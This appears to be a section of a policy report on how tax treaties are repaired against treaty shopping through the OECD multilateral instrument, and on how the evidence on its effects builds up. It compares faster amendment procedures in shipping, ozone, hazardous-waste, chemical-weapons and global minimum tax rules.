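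A short delay can postpone new treaty terms on withholding taxes by a year, because they take effect only on 1 January. The MLI entered into force for Mongolia on 1 January 2025, but Indonesia did not confirm its procedures for their 1996 treaty until 12 January 2026. Indonesia needed to notify the OECD by 2 December 2025 for the new terms to apply from 1 January 2026. Because it was about six weeks late, the terms will apply to withholding taxes only from 1 January 2027, RegFollower reports.

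### How long signatories took

Nearly all the variation in timing comes from what governments do between signing and ratifying. Argentina and Montenegro are close to the two extremes.

| | Argentina | Montenegro |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 7 June 2017 | 12 November 2025 |
| Ratification deposited | 29 September 2025 | 6 May 2026 |
| MLI in force | 1 January 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
| From signature to ratification | 8 years 4 months | just under 6 months |
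| From ratification to entry into force | 3 months | nearly 4 months |

Both countries signed the same text and faced the same waiting period. According to RegFollower, Montenegro published its ratification law on 31 December 2025, seven weeks after signing. It then took four months to deposit the ratification with the OECD, longer than it had taken to pass the law. Its provisional list has 40 treaties, so a short list doesn't explain its speed. Where its treaty partners are ready, the new terms will apply to withholding taxes from 1 January 2027, the same day as for Spain and Argentina, which signed more than eight years before Montenegro.

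Thailand was faster still. It signed on 9 February 2022, ratified 50 days later and had the MLI in force on 1 July. It had presumably done most of the domestic work before signing, so the time from signature probably understates how long its government needed.

The typical time from signature to entry into force depends on how one treats signatories that have not ratified. The OECD's *Signataires et parties à la Convention multilatérale pour la mise en œuvre*, the official list of January 2026, names 107 signatories. Including Montenegro's later ratification, 91 have ratified and 16 have not. The median time among the 91 is 2.5 years, but that figure leaves out the countries that have been slowest.

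The median for all 107 signatories is 2.9 years, assuming that the 16 that have not finished will each take longer than the median. That is certain for most of them, but Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Antigua and Barbuda, and Brazil signed only in 2024 or 2025 and could still finish sooner. Without these four, the median is 2.8 years, so the assumption makes little difference.

The 68 that signed on the first day are the best group for measuring progress, because all of them have had more than eight years since signing. The last column in the table matters more for treaties, because both partners need to have the MLI in force.

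| Years after signing | In force | Share of the 68 | Share of pairs with both in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 31% | 9% |
| 4 | 48 | 71% | 50% |
| 6 | 59 | 87% | 75% |
| 8 | 61 | 90% | 80% |

If the instrument is in force for n of the 68 countries, the share of pairs in which it is in force for both is n(n − 1) ÷ (68 × 67). After two years it was in force for 21 countries, nearly a third of the group, but they could apply the new terms to only 21 × 20 ÷ 4,556, or 9%, of the possible treaties among the 68. Not every pair has a treaty, so this figure is only a rough guide to the share of actual treaties.

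The share of pairs passed one half on 1 July 2021, when the MLI entered into force for Greece and Hungary. That was just over four years after signing, although the median country in the group took two years and ten months. Withholding taxes would then change on 1 January 2022 at the earliest. A typical country's ratification time is therefore a poor estimate of how long a typical treaty takes to change.

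Six of the 68 have still not ratified, more than nine years after signing: Colombia, Fiji, Gabon, Italy, Kuwait and Türkiye. The 39 later signatories were not clearly faster as a group, even though they could learn from the others. Their median is 3.1 years, or 2.6 without the four recent signatories.

### Treaties changed and still to change

The number of matched treaties, those that both partners want to change, has grown as more countries have joined the MLI. The OECD's 2018 brochure *Multilateral Instrument* counted 78 members and more than 1,200 matched treaties in March 2018, before the MLI had changed any. By January 2023 there were 100 members and about 1,850 matched treaties. When Brazil became the 106th member in October 2025, there were around 2,000, according to RegFollower.

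Fewer treaties have actually been changed. RegFollower reports that in May 2026, after Montenegro ratified the MLI, it had modified more than 1,600 treaties, and about 400 more were waiting for signatories to ratify. The same figures were already in use around the turn of the year. The count seems to depend on ratification, so it may include some treaties whose new terms do not yet apply to payments, such as the one between Spain and Argentina.

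About four fifths of the matched treaties have therefore changed, which is a real achievement compared with the renegotiation times in the table. If 107 countries had each renegotiated two treaties a year, they would have finished only about 960 in the nine years after the first signing. The MLI changed more than 1,600 in that time, many of them well before the nine years were up. At four a year, however, the countries would have finished about 1,900, so the MLI's advantage depends on how fast governments would have negotiated without it.

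The 1,600 treaties are only about half of the more than 3,000 tax treaties worldwide. The others can still be protected, because governments can renegotiate treaties themselves and some older treaties already contain adequate rules against abuse. But the MLI can repair a treaty only if both partners choose to include it.

### Why some treaties stay outside

Much of the gap comes from treaties that only one partner has listed. In January 2023 the OECD reported that members had listed over 2,900 treaties, of which about 1,850 matched. The 2,900 must count each treaty once, because the matched treaties alone account for about 3,700 entries on countries' lists. Only one partner had therefore listed the remaining 1,050 or so. The other partner either had not joined the MLI or had joined but left the treaty off its list.

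Some one-sided listings end when the missing partner signs the MLI or adds the treaty to its list. Georgia and Ukraine extended their lists in late 2025. But a government that profits from conduit companies can delay by omitting the treaty its partner is worried about, even if it signs the MLI and lists other treaties that hardly matter for treaty shopping. The partner cannot override the omission and has to use the older methods, such as renegotiating or ending the treaty.

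In some of the remaining cases, neither government has listed the treaty. The two governments may already be negotiating a replacement, may think the treaty is adequate, or may both be content with the investment it brings in. An official count cannot show which reason applies, although only in the last case are the governments leaving a loophole open on purpose.

The largest absence from the MLI is the United States, which helped shape the rules on treaty abuse but has not signed. The MLI therefore cannot cover any American treaty, even if the other partner lists it. Many American treaties already have LOB articles against treaty shopping into the United States, so the absence matters more for the MLI's other provisions, such as those that stop companies from artificially avoiding a taxable presence in a country.

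Late ratification by large economies adds to the gap. Of the 19 countries in the G20, 15 have the MLI in force. The United States has not signed it, and Brazil, Italy and Türkiye have signed but not ratified. At least one of these four countries is in 66 of the 171 possible pairs of G20 countries, or 39%. Kluwer International Tax Blog was right to doubt that the leading economies would quickly bind themselves to a multilateral treaty. It is much less certain that they would have amended their treaties one by one any sooner, since the same legislatures would have had to approve the changes.

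Each gap is a possible new route for the owner in country C from the earlier example. The MLI leaves fewer gaps, but the owner can use the public lists of treaties and ratification dates to look for those that remain, and a program could compare the lists in seconds.

### Reading a treaty that has changed

The MLI saves governments from renegotiating each treaty, but it makes the result harder to read. Because it does not rewrite the older treaty, lawyers have to read the two documents together, as Conventus Law (2018) explains. They must check whether and when each country ratified the MLI, when the new terms take effect, and which of them apply. Some MLI provisions replace the corresponding article in the older treaty, some modify it, and some apply only where the older treaty has no such article.

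The OECD offers a database that projects the outcome of matching, and many governments publish combined texts. In April 2026, France published a separate annex listing the starting dates for each of its 68 modified treaties. The underlying notifications can also contain errors. In December 2025, Finland corrected a reference in its treaty with Brazil from Article 26 to Article 24.

Software would be good at this kind of work because most of the steps consist of comparing lists and dates. The same comparison could reveal a mismatch to a taxpayer, such as a treaty whose new terms apply to profits in one country months before they do in the other. Indonesia and Mongolia, for example, will have different starting dates for taxes other than withholding taxes. The repair introduces these differences, though they are usually temporary.

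### Using the MLI for another loophole

Members can extend an existing fix fairly quickly. If a country adds a treaty that its partner has already listed, the new terms normally apply to withholding taxes from the first 1 January at least 30 days after the OECD announces the addition, a wait of one to 13 months. If a country withdraws a reservation, the wait is six to 18 months. Reservations about internal procedures can lengthen both periods, but neither change requires all members to ratify again.

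If closing a loophole requires new wording, any member can propose an amendment to the MLI. The OECD must call a conference if a third of the members support the request for one within six months. The article on amendments sets no deadline for a decision and no procedure for making a change binding. Members can also add a protocol, a supplementary treaty, but it binds only those that separately agree to join it.

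A protocol would take less time to negotiate because the members already have a working method for changing many treaties at once. But each government would still have to ratify it, which is the slowest part of the process. Some other treaties avoid this delay with procedures that bind every member that does not object. If governments ratified a protocol as quickly as the first-day signatories ratified the MLI, it would be in force for half the pairs of governments just over four years after signing.

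## Checking whether the fix works

In 2017, Pascal Saint-Amans of the OECD predicted that the MLI would change companies' behaviour by killing treaty shopping. For that to happen, the new rules have to be in the treaties, tax authorities and courts have to apply them, and companies have to give up their conduits instead of adapting them. Governments have carefully counted the treaties that contain the new rules, but much less is known about how the rules are enforced and how companies respond.

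### How many treaties contain the rules

The Inclusive Framework, the group of countries and territories that have joined the BEPS project, had more than 145 members by 2025, according to RegFollower. From 2018 to 2023 it reviewed its members' tax treaties every year. Each member filled in a questionnaire, listing its treaties in force and stating whether each met the minimum standard on treaty abuse, usually through the principal purpose test (PPT).

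The figures up to 2020 in this table come from the OECD's third review, *Prevention of Tax Treaty Abuse* (2021). Those for 2021 and 2022 come from the fifth review, which has the same title and uses data from May 2022.

| Date | Compliant treaties between members | All treaties between members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | very few | 1,940 | close to zero |
| June 2019 | about 60 | 2,145 | 3% |
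| July 2020 | over 350 | 2,295 | 15% |
| 2021 | about 700 | about 2,350 | about 30% |
| May 2022 | about 975 | at least 2,385 | at most 41% |

The 2021 row is an estimate, and its total is the midpoint between the totals for the neighbouring years. About 650 treaties complied through the MLI that year, and a smaller number complied through bilateral changes.

The sixth and latest full review used data from 31 May 2023. According to Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog, it found that most treaties between members either complied or would do so shortly. This wording groups treaties that already stop a conduit with those that still let it through. Full reviews now happen only every five years, so the next may not come before 2028. By May 2026 the MLI had changed more than 1,600 treaties, perhaps up to about two thirds of those between members. That share is a rough guess, because some of the 1,600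 may involve non-members and some of the changes may not yet apply to payments.

### What the count can and cannot show

The MLI clearly caused most of the rise. In July 2020, countries where it had begun to take effect had on average about 30% of their treaties in compliance, against about 1.5% elsewhere. Countries keen to stop treaty shopping may have ratified first and would perhaps have improved their treaties anyway. But Sweden and the United Kingdom ratified within a week of each other in June 2018, and two years later 35 of the 131 British treaties complied and only 2 of the 81 Swedish ones. Sweden had made the same reservation about internal procedures as Spain. Bilateral repair was almost negligible by comparison, with only 17 treaties waiting for a signed amendment to enter into force, while more than 1,300 were due to change through the MLI.

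Official summaries can overstate coverage. According to the fifth review, the MLI was bringing more than 85% of members' treaties into compliance. But the about 850 treaties that already complied through the MLI and the about 870 awaiting ratification together make up at most 72% of the total. The higher figure may include treaties that members only planned to add.

The share also leaves out treaties with countries outside the Inclusive Framework. Members had about 905 of these in 2020, and only about 20 complied. Including them lowers that year's share from 15% to 12%.

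Members assess their own treaties. Under a method they adopted in 2021, a country draws up a plan for a non-compliant treaty if it thinks the treaty could create opportunities for treaty shopping. It doesn't need a plan if it explains why the treaty raises no material concern. A government that earns money from conduits has a reason to offer that explanation, although its treaty partner can still ask to change the treaty.

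A country whose partner refuses to cooperate can complain in writing to the OECD. One member did so in 2019 about a 1994 tax treaty among eleven Caribbean states, which exempts dividends entirely and could let some income escape tax altogether. The states had already found the treaty difficult to renegotiate. The complaint drew attention to the problem but could not compel anyone to solve it. A year later the states had still not modernised the treaty, and the OECD cited hurricanes and the pandemic among the obstacles to starting talks.

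The OECD's *BEPS Minimum Standards* (2025) calls the results of the reviews impressive. That is fair for treaty wording, given the rise from almost nothing to about two fifths in four years. But the questionnaires did not measure how often tax authorities refused a benefit, or how much money still passed through conduits.

### Applying the rules in court

Every treaty that complied in July 2020 relied on the PPT, and only 31 of them added a limitation on benefits article. The repair therefore depends heavily on how officials and judges interpret one general sentence. That sentence has applied to payments through the MLI only since January 2019, and for much less time in most treaties. A court can interpret it only after a tax authority has audited the company, demanded the tax and defended its decision, so case law is bound to arrive years after the treaty text.

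Older doctrines against abuse show how long this can take. EU directives normally exempt dividends and interest from withholding tax when they are paid between related companies in different member states. In a group of cases, Denmark refused the exemption because the companies receiving the money appeared to be conduits. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on these cases in February 2019, holding that national authorities must refuse the exemption in cases of abuse, even if their own law has no specific rule saying so. Signs of abuse included that the receiving company had no real business of its own and had to pass the money on soon after receiving it.

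One of the cases, *Y Denmark*, concerned an American group whose Danish company had paid dividends to a parent company in Cyprus in 2005 and 2006. The European ruling came more than 13 years after the first dividend and settled only how to interpret EU law. The Danish Supreme Court decided the case in January 2023, about 17 years after that dividend.

Court rulings have one advantage over treaty changes because they can apply to past payments. Tax authorities can't use the MLI to recover tax on interest that a company paid before the new terms took effect. In the Danish cases, the authorities could still pursue tax from more than a decade earlier because they had raised their claims in time. The prospect of such a ruling may deter companies before any court rules, but it leaves honest companies unsure for years whether they owe tax.

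Judges can also weaken a fix. Some countries tax a parent company on the income of its low-taxed foreign subsidiaries. In its 2006 *Cadbury Schweppes* ruling, the EU court held that, within the European Economic Area, governments could apply such laws only to wholly artificial arrangements, such as letter-box companies. The eleven EU countries with these laws had to exempt subsidiaries with real economic activity. Law360's *EU Top Court Poised To Clarify Cross-Border Tax Rules* previews a later case about whether authorities can refuse a withholding tax exemption for abuse when the parent company is genuine. The answer matters for any group that has turned a shell company into a staffed office.

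The PPT can also be hard to apply because an official may have to establish why a group set up a company many years ago. An adviser in International Tax Review's *The MLI wipes out Indian jurisprudence on treaty shopping* suggested a defence for investors in India. India used to tax the company that paid a dividend, not the shareholder. A group that set up its holding company under that system could argue that it can't have been trying to reduce a shareholder tax that did not exist. The argument is plausible if the group has left the structure unchanged, but weaker if it later rearranged the structure to obtain a treaty rate.

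Not every government will pursue such disputes. In *The limited impact of the BEPS Multilateral Instrument*, published by the International Centre for Tax and Development, Antonia Hohmann explains that a country with a weak tax administration gives up more when it assigns staff to enforce the rules. Such countries were also less likely to join the MLI. A treaty can therefore count as compliant in a peer review even if nobody in the source country has time to question a conduit.

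### Whether investment through conduits fell

*Multilateral tax treaty revision to combat tax avoidance* (Hohmann, Merlo and Riedel, 2025) provides the best direct evidence on behaviour. It found that treaty shopping had not dropped significantly and rejected the idea that the MLI had ended it. In her summary for the ICTD, Hohmann writes that investment through conduit countries declined "moderately at best", and that this result held across different versions of the analysis.

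A statistically insignificant result means that the data cannot reliably distinguish the change from zero, not that nothing changed. The finding by Hohmann and colleagues is compatible with a modest decline in treaty shopping, but not with the near disappearance that the OECD had predicted. The finding is also early. The study first appeared in 2023, and only a year earlier at least 59% of the treaties between Inclusive Framework members had not yet complied. Even a perfect rule could not have ended treaty shopping across the whole network by then.

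Economists commonly estimate the effect of a treaty change by comparing routes whose treaties changed with routes whose treaties did not, before and after the change. The estimate is the difference between the two trends. Suppose investment worth 100 passes through each group, and the new rules cause 10 to leave the first group. The table shows how timing and displacement can distort the result.

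| What happens to the 10 | Changed routes, before and after | Unchanged routes, before and after | Estimated effect | Actual change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All leaves after the rules take effect | 100 to 90 | 100 to 100 | −10 | −10 |
| Half leaves before the study's first measurement | 95 to 90 | 100 to 100 | −5 | −10 |
| All moves to unchanged routes | 100 to 90 | 100 to 110 | −20 | 0 |

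In the second case, companies act before the change takes effect, so the estimate is too small. This is a serious possibility for the MLI, because advisers had more than two years to act between the adoption of its text and the first changes. In the third case, companies only switch treaties and the total stays the same, but the estimate is twice the rule's actual effect on the changed routes.

The two groups of routes may also have differed from the start. Countries with stronger tax administrations, and those that received more investment through conduits, were more likely to join the MLI. If that investment was already growing or shrinking for another reason, someone who simply compared the two groups would attribute the difference to the MLI.

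Other reforms took effect at around the same time. An EU directive of 2016 required fifteen member states to introduce rules on low-taxed foreign subsidiaries by the end of 2018, just before the first MLI changes took effect. *Tax Rules and Capital Reallocation* (Jamal, 2025) studies limits on interest deductions, which more than ninety countries adopted within a decade. If country A limits how much interest its companies can deduct, the loan through the conduit in B becomes less attractive even if the treaty between A and B stays the same. The pandemic then disrupted international investment in 2020. Researchers can adjust for some of this, but no method can completely separate the effects of several changes on the same companies in the same year.

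### Keeping the route by hiring staff

Hohmann and colleagues also found signs that companies had expanded their real activity in conduit countries. The PPT encourages this, since a staffed office is much more likely than a shell company to pass the test.

In the earlier example, routing the loan through country B left the owner 298,000 a year better off. If two employees and an office in B cost 150,000 a year, the owner still keeps about half the gain and has some evidence of a real business, though a court might decide that two people who only manage one loan are not enough. A larger group can spread the cost of an office over many loans. Country A would still lose its 300,000 in withholding tax.

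This helps explain why conduit countries supported a reform that seemed to threaten their business. According to the ICTD, all of them signed the MLI early and listed most of their treaties. In the theoretical model by Hohmann and colleagues, a conduit country can gain from rules against treaty shopping because companies move jobs and offices there to escape the rules. Campaigners doubted early on that a conduit country's signature would change much. When Mauritius signed in July 2017, the Tax Justice Network published an article titled *Half measures mean Mauritius will continue to be a tax haven* (2017).

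There are better data on how companies respond to a different set of rules that also reward real activity. In *Do Substance Rules Have Substance?*, Gschossmann and Pfrang (2026) used company accounts and ownership records to study European laws on low-taxed subsidiaries. They first compared multinationals based in EU countries that had to add an exemption to these laws after *Cadbury Schweppes* with multinationals based in EU countries that had no laws on low-taxed subsidiaries, from 2002 to 2009. After the ruling, the share of new subsidiaries that the affected groups set up in low-tax countries rose by 28% in relative terms (for example, from 10% to 12.8%). There was no corresponding change in high-tax countries.

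They then looked at the EU countries that introduced such laws under the 2016 directive. Using data from 2012 to 2019, they compared subsidiaries newly subject to the laws with subsidiaries that already were. Staff costs rose substantially in the newly affected low-tax subsidiaries. The number of employees rose only modestly, and not in every version of the analysis. There was no significant effect on fixed assets such as buildings and machinery. Employment and staff costs fell in the same groups' subsidiaries in high-tax countries. The groups seem to have moved jobs, or at least the reporting of jobs, to where this helped lower their tax.

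The 28% can't be applied to the MLI because these laws are not tax treaties and their vague exemption for real activity differs from the PPT. But the incentive is similar, and Gschossmann and Pfrang found the strongest response among subsidiaries with the most tax to save and the least activity to begin with, a description that fits conduit companies well.

Whether this counts as failure is debatable. The BEPS project aimed to tax profits where economic activity takes place, and a staffed office in B is economic activity. If the office would exist without the treaty, the rules have worked as intended, but if the group hired people mainly to protect a tax rate, it is spending more to follow the wording of the rules while still defeating their purpose. Similarly, many late exploits in the SocioHack simulation kept their old mechanism and changed only what the patches had targeted.

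### Moving to treaties the fix does not reach

A company can also look for a treaty that has not changed. In 2020 the OECD identified more than 500 treaties between Inclusive Framework members that the MLI would not modify as things stood, because one partner had not signed the MLI or had not listed the treaty under it. When the OECD asked some governments why they had left a treaty off their lists, they generally said they planned to renegotiate it more broadly.

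Some of these gaps have since closed. Bahrain, Mongolia, Thailand and Viet Nam, which together had more than 125 of the unprotected treaties in 2020, later signed the MLI. But according to the ICTD summary, companies will still have a reason to use countries outside the MLI, even if its members eventually stop treaty shopping among themselves. This is evidence of an incentive, but it doesn't measure how much money has moved. To show displacement, researchers would have to find that investment fell on protected routes and rose on comparable unprotected ones by more than other reforms could explain.

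A treaty that complies can still have other gaps. Suppose the company in B holds its loan through a branch in country D. B exempts the branch's profits because it expects D to tax them, but D barely taxes them. A still grants the low treaty rate because the company is resident in B. The MLI contains an optional rule against this, but only 29 countries had chosen it by June 2021. Since both treaty partners have to choose it, the rule applied to 141 treaties, or about 8% of the roughly 1,700 that the MLI was then due to change. The PPT may still apply to a branch that a group set up to get the treaty rate, but the official has to show that purpose instead of checking how much tax D collects.

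### When a verdict becomes possible

The table shows how long after the MLI entered into force in July 2018 different kinds of evidence became, or might become, available. The last two rows apply the delays in *Aiken* and *Y Denmark* to a payment made in January 2019.

| Evidence | Date | Time after entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| First payments under the new terms | January 2019 | 6 months |
| MLI in force for half the pairs of first-day signatories | July 2021 | 3 years |
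| First version of the study by Hohmann and colleagues | 2023 | about 5 years |
| Court ruling, with the delay in *Aiken* | 2026 | about 8 years |
| EU court ruling, with the delay in *Y Denmark* | 2032 | about 14 years |

A fair test of whether the new rules changed behaviour needs several years of data from after most of the relevant treaties contained them. January 2022 was the earliest that withholding taxes could change for half the pairs of first-day signatories. Three years of payments would run to the end of 2024, and collecting and analysing the data might take another two, so a reasonably firm conclusion would be possible around the end of 2026, more than eight years after the MLI entered into force. Judging whether courts apply the PPT consistently will probably take longer, because higher courts in several countries must first rule on similar facts.

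Governments could get some evidence sooner of whether a fix works if they published how often they refused benefits under the PPT and how much income left through each treaty partner. The US Treasury's totals for 1983 were enough to make the Antilles route stand out. Annual figures like these could show within a year or two that payments had moved from B to D, though they would not prove what caused the change.

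## Amendment procedures that work faster

The slowest part of the multilateral instrument (MLI) was the wait for governments to ratify it. Several treaties on shipping, the environment and chemical weapons avoid most of this delay, because their members agreed in advance how later changes would become binding. The table sorts the procedures by whose consent they need.

| Procedure | A change binds a government when | A government stays out by |
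|---|---|---|
| Ratified amendment | it ratifies the change | doing nothing |
| Tacit acceptance | a deadline passes without its objection | objecting in time |
| Decision binding all parties | the parties adopt the change | leaving the treaty |
| Agreed guidance | its own law applies the guidance | leaving its law as it is |

### Waiting for ratification

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts gases that damage the ozone layer. Makers of cooling equipment replaced many of them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm the ozone layer but do warm the atmosphere. The protocol did not control HFCs, so its parties agreed in Kigali on 15 October 2016 to add them. Under the United Nations' *Adoption of Amendment*, the Kigali Amendment would enter into force on 1 January 2019 if at least 20 parties had ratified it. Two ratifications on 17 November 2017 took the number past 20, more than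 a year before that date, according to IISD's *Kigali Amendment enters into force bringing promise of reduced global warming*.

The low threshold let the amendment take effect early, but with limited membership. The Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025) shows that 65 parties had ratified by 1 January 2019, not including China, India, Russia or the United States. China and India ratified in 2021, and the United States in October 2022. Half of the 169 parties on the list had ratified by early October 2019, nearly three years after the deal, so a typical government took about as long as it did with the MLI.

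The Basel Convention of 1989, which regulates trade in hazardous waste, had a much higher threshold. In 1995 its members adopted the Ban Amendment, which prohibits members of the OECD and the EU, plus Liechtenstein, from exporting such waste to other countries. The Basel Convention's *Entry into force of amendment to UN treaty boosts efforts* (2019) explains that the amendment needed ratification by 66 of the 87 states that were parties on 22 September 1995. Croatia provided the last ratification needed in September 2019, and the ban entered into force on 5 December, more than 24 years after its adoption. Ratifications by states that joined the convention later did not count toward the threshold. Agence Europe's *Ban on shipment of hazardous waste from rich to poor countries* (2019) reported 97 ratifications by then, so about 31 of them had not helped to meet it.

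The ban binds only the countries that ratify it. As of September 2019, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and South Korea had not ratified it, although they are the kind of exporter the ban targets. But many developed countries had already banned these exports themselves, so the 24 years overstate how long the trade stayed open.

### Silence as consent

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has tried two procedures for amending its rules on safety at sea. Under its early conventions, an amendment usually needed acceptance by two thirds of the member governments. According to IMO's *Conventions*, governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 safety convention (SOLAS) between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force. In 1974 governments put all six into a new convention.

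For most of its technical annexes, the new convention treats a government's silence on an amendment as acceptance, where silence previously counted as refusal. An amendment is accepted two years after governments receive it unless more than a third of them object or the objectors have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. According to the clause in the legal database i-law, a two-thirds vote can change this period, but not to less than a year. The IMO reports that amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

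Suppose a convention has 120 members. Seventy accept an amendment, 20 object, and 30 never respond because their ministries are busy with other things. Under the old rule the amendment fails, because only 58% of members accepted it. Under tacit acceptance it passes, because only 17% objected (assuming they do not have half the tonnage), and it binds the 100 members that did not object. The results differ because the 30 silent governments count against the amendment under the old rule and in its favour under tacit acceptance.

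The Basel Convention also avoids ratification when its members revise the lists of wastes in its annexes. Revisions adopted in 2002, 2013 and 2019 entered into force after about 11, 12 and 10 months, according to the dates in the UK government's *Amendments to the Basel Convention* (2024). These times are not directly comparable with the 24 years for the Ban Amendment, because a revised list is usually a much smaller change than a ban on a whole trade.

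### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

Parties to the Montreal Protocol can "adjust" the limits on producing and consuming gases it already controls, and parties that disagree cannot opt out. The procedure has three steps.

1. The secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
2. The parties try to reach consensus. If they cannot, the *Montreal Protocol* allows a two-thirds vote as a last resort. An amended voting rule published by the Ozone Secretariat also requires a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
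3. The UN notifies all parties. Six months later the decision binds every one of them, unless it sets a different date.

A proposal therefore normally needs at least a year to become law. The stage after adoption has been consistently short. Adjustments adopted on 7 December 1995 took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Another set, adopted on 9 November 2018, took effect on 21 June 2019, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018). By 21 June 2019, only 74 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, which the same group of countries had adopted in 2016.

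The 2018 adjustment was minor, and probably no government would have fought it. It allowed small amounts of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an older family of gases, for existing fire-protection equipment, rocket engine manufacturing and the treatment of burns.

### Adding Novichok to a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not the chemical is on the convention's lists. These lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals governments must declare and open to inspection. The convention itself is very hard to amend. Under Article XV, a majority of all parties must vote for an amendment, with none against, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it.

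The schedules have an easier amendment procedure. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, has 90 days to make a recommendation on a proposal. If it recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change counts as approved. It binds all parties 180 days after they receive notice. Without an objection, the process should take about a year. If any party objects, the proposal goes to the next annual conference of all the parties.

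Governments used this procedure after somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The poison was one of the Novichok nerve agents, a group the schedules did not cover. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) gives the dates up to the conference. The last two dates come from *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), a notice from the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the convention.

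| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Attack in Salisbury |
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding the agents |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the change |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference of the parties approves it |
| 7 June 2020 | The change binds all parties |

The first seven months passed without a formal proposal. Guatemala raised the possibility of a change within a month of the attack, and Russia soon asked the organisation's staff to draft one, but only a member state can start the procedure. The Council then used all of its 90 days. Russia objected just before the silent period ended. Without that objection, the change would have taken effect around October 2019, about eight months earlier than it did.

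Russia had also proposed additions, which the Council rejected in February 2019. At the November conference, the parties adopted both the original proposal and a modified version of Russia's. Russia dropped its objection after the others accepted its list, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. A single government could delay the change and win something in return, but it could not block the change alone, although it could have blocked an ordinary amendment that way.

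Here too, the length of the repair depends on the starting date. The organisation's scientific advisers had considered Novichok agents as early as 2011, but could not verify the information about them published by researchers and in a few books. Measured from 2011, the repair took about nine years.

The new entries were also narrow. In August 2020, about two months after they took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was not on any schedule. Its structure combined features of several of the newly listed chemicals. Kelle uses the case to point out the limits of relying on lists. The case does not prove that the attackers chose the variant to avoid the schedules, and a state with a secret weapons programme would be unlikely to declare it anyway. The convention's general prohibition still applied because it depends on intent, like the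 principal purpose test in tax treaties.

### Guidance on the global minimum tax

Pillar Two, the successor to the BEPS project, sets a minimum tax for large multinationals. If a group pays less than 15% tax on its profit in a country, governments charge a top-up tax. A group that pays 10 million on a profit of 100 million there would owe about another 5 million, leaving aside an allowance for staff and buildings. The Inclusive Framework published model rules in December 2021. Countries put the rules into their own law, and the Inclusive Framework keeps issuing guidance on how to apply them.

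A full calculation for every country is a lot of work, so in December 2022 the Inclusive Framework agreed on a temporary safe harbour. It lets a group skip the calculation for a country if simpler figures from its existing reports pass a test. The shortcut left a gap. Suppose a company earns 100 and pays 10 in tax, a rate of 10%. It borrows from another company in its group and records 40 of interest as an expense. Its country does not allow the deduction, so its tax stays at 10, and the lender records no matching income. The reported profit falls to 60 and the rate rises to 16.7%, so the group passes the test and owes no top-up tax.

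The repair came in December 2023. As Alvarez & Marsal's *A&M Tax Policy Quarterly Outlook* (2026) explains, new guidance required groups to correct their figures for three kinds of arrangement:

- An expense in one company without matching income in the other, as in the example.
- A loss that two companies both count.
- A tax payment that counts in two countries.

In the example the group has to add the 40 back, and the rate returns to 10%. The group then has to do the full calculation.

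The correction applies to arrangements that companies entered into after 15 December 2022. Governments took a year to agree on it, but they set the cut-off date at about the time the safe harbour appeared, so a company that found the gap in January 2023 would lose its advantage just as one that found it in November would. Backdating removes most of the reward for finding a gap early, which could matter a great deal if AI makes gaps easy to find. It also means that companies cannot fully rely on the published rules before governments agree on a correction.

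But the guidance does not change anyone's tax by itself. If a country's statute adopts the Inclusive Framework's guidance, including later updates, the correction can apply without a new law. If parliament copied the rules into the statute, it has to amend the statute, and some constitutions make it difficult to tax past transactions. The 12 months therefore measure only how long governments took to agree. The correction takes legal effect at different times in different countries, and the gap stays open where a government never makes the needed change to its law.

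The repair was also narrow, as it covered only the safe harbour. The full rules contained a single provision against this kind of arbitrage, limited to loans within a group. On 5 January 2026 the Inclusive Framework approved a package that includes a permanent safe harbour with broader principles. One of them bars a group from recording income from its own companies later than the matching expense, or in a smaller amount. In the same package, the Framework promised a general anti-arbitrage rule for the full calculation. At the end of July 2026, two years and seven months after the first repair, Alvarez & Marsal still said that rule was expected.

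The European Commission proposed a different fix in June 2026. EU law already requires member states to disregard artificial arrangements that companies set up largely to save corporate tax. The proposal would delete the word "corporate" so that the rule clearly covers top-up taxes too.

Governments can also use guidance to loosen rules. The January 2026 "side-by-side" package lets the American tax system operate alongside the minimum tax. The United States had objected to other countries' top-up taxes on American groups, and Congress had considered retaliatory taxes. In June 2025 the G7 governments agreed that American groups should be largely exempt, and the Inclusive Framework approved the package about six months later. The power to change rules without a treaty lets a body close gaps quickly, but it also allows a powerful member to press for changes to rules that were already settled.

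### What the fast cases had in common

| Case | Trigger | Decision | Legal effect | Months from decision to effect | Can a party stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Ban Amendment | Waste exports to poorer countries | September 1995 | December 2019 | 290 | Yes |
| Kigali Amendment | Warming caused by HFCs | October 2016 | January 2019 | 26 | Yes |
| SOLAS amendments since 1974 | Changes in shipping technology | Various | Various | Usually 18 to 24 | Yes, by objecting |
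| Basel waste lists | Revision of the lists | May 2019 | March 2020 | 10 | Yes, by objecting |
| Montreal adjustment | Remaining uses of HCFCs | November 2018 | June 2019 | 7 | No |
| Novichok agents | Attack in March 2018 | November 2019 | June 2020 | 6 | No |
| Minimum tax, safe harbour repair | Safe harbour of December 2022 | December 2023 | Through national law | Varies | Yes, by not changing its law |
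| Minimum tax, side-by-side | American pressure in 2025 | January 2026 | Through national law | Varies | Yes, by not changing its law |

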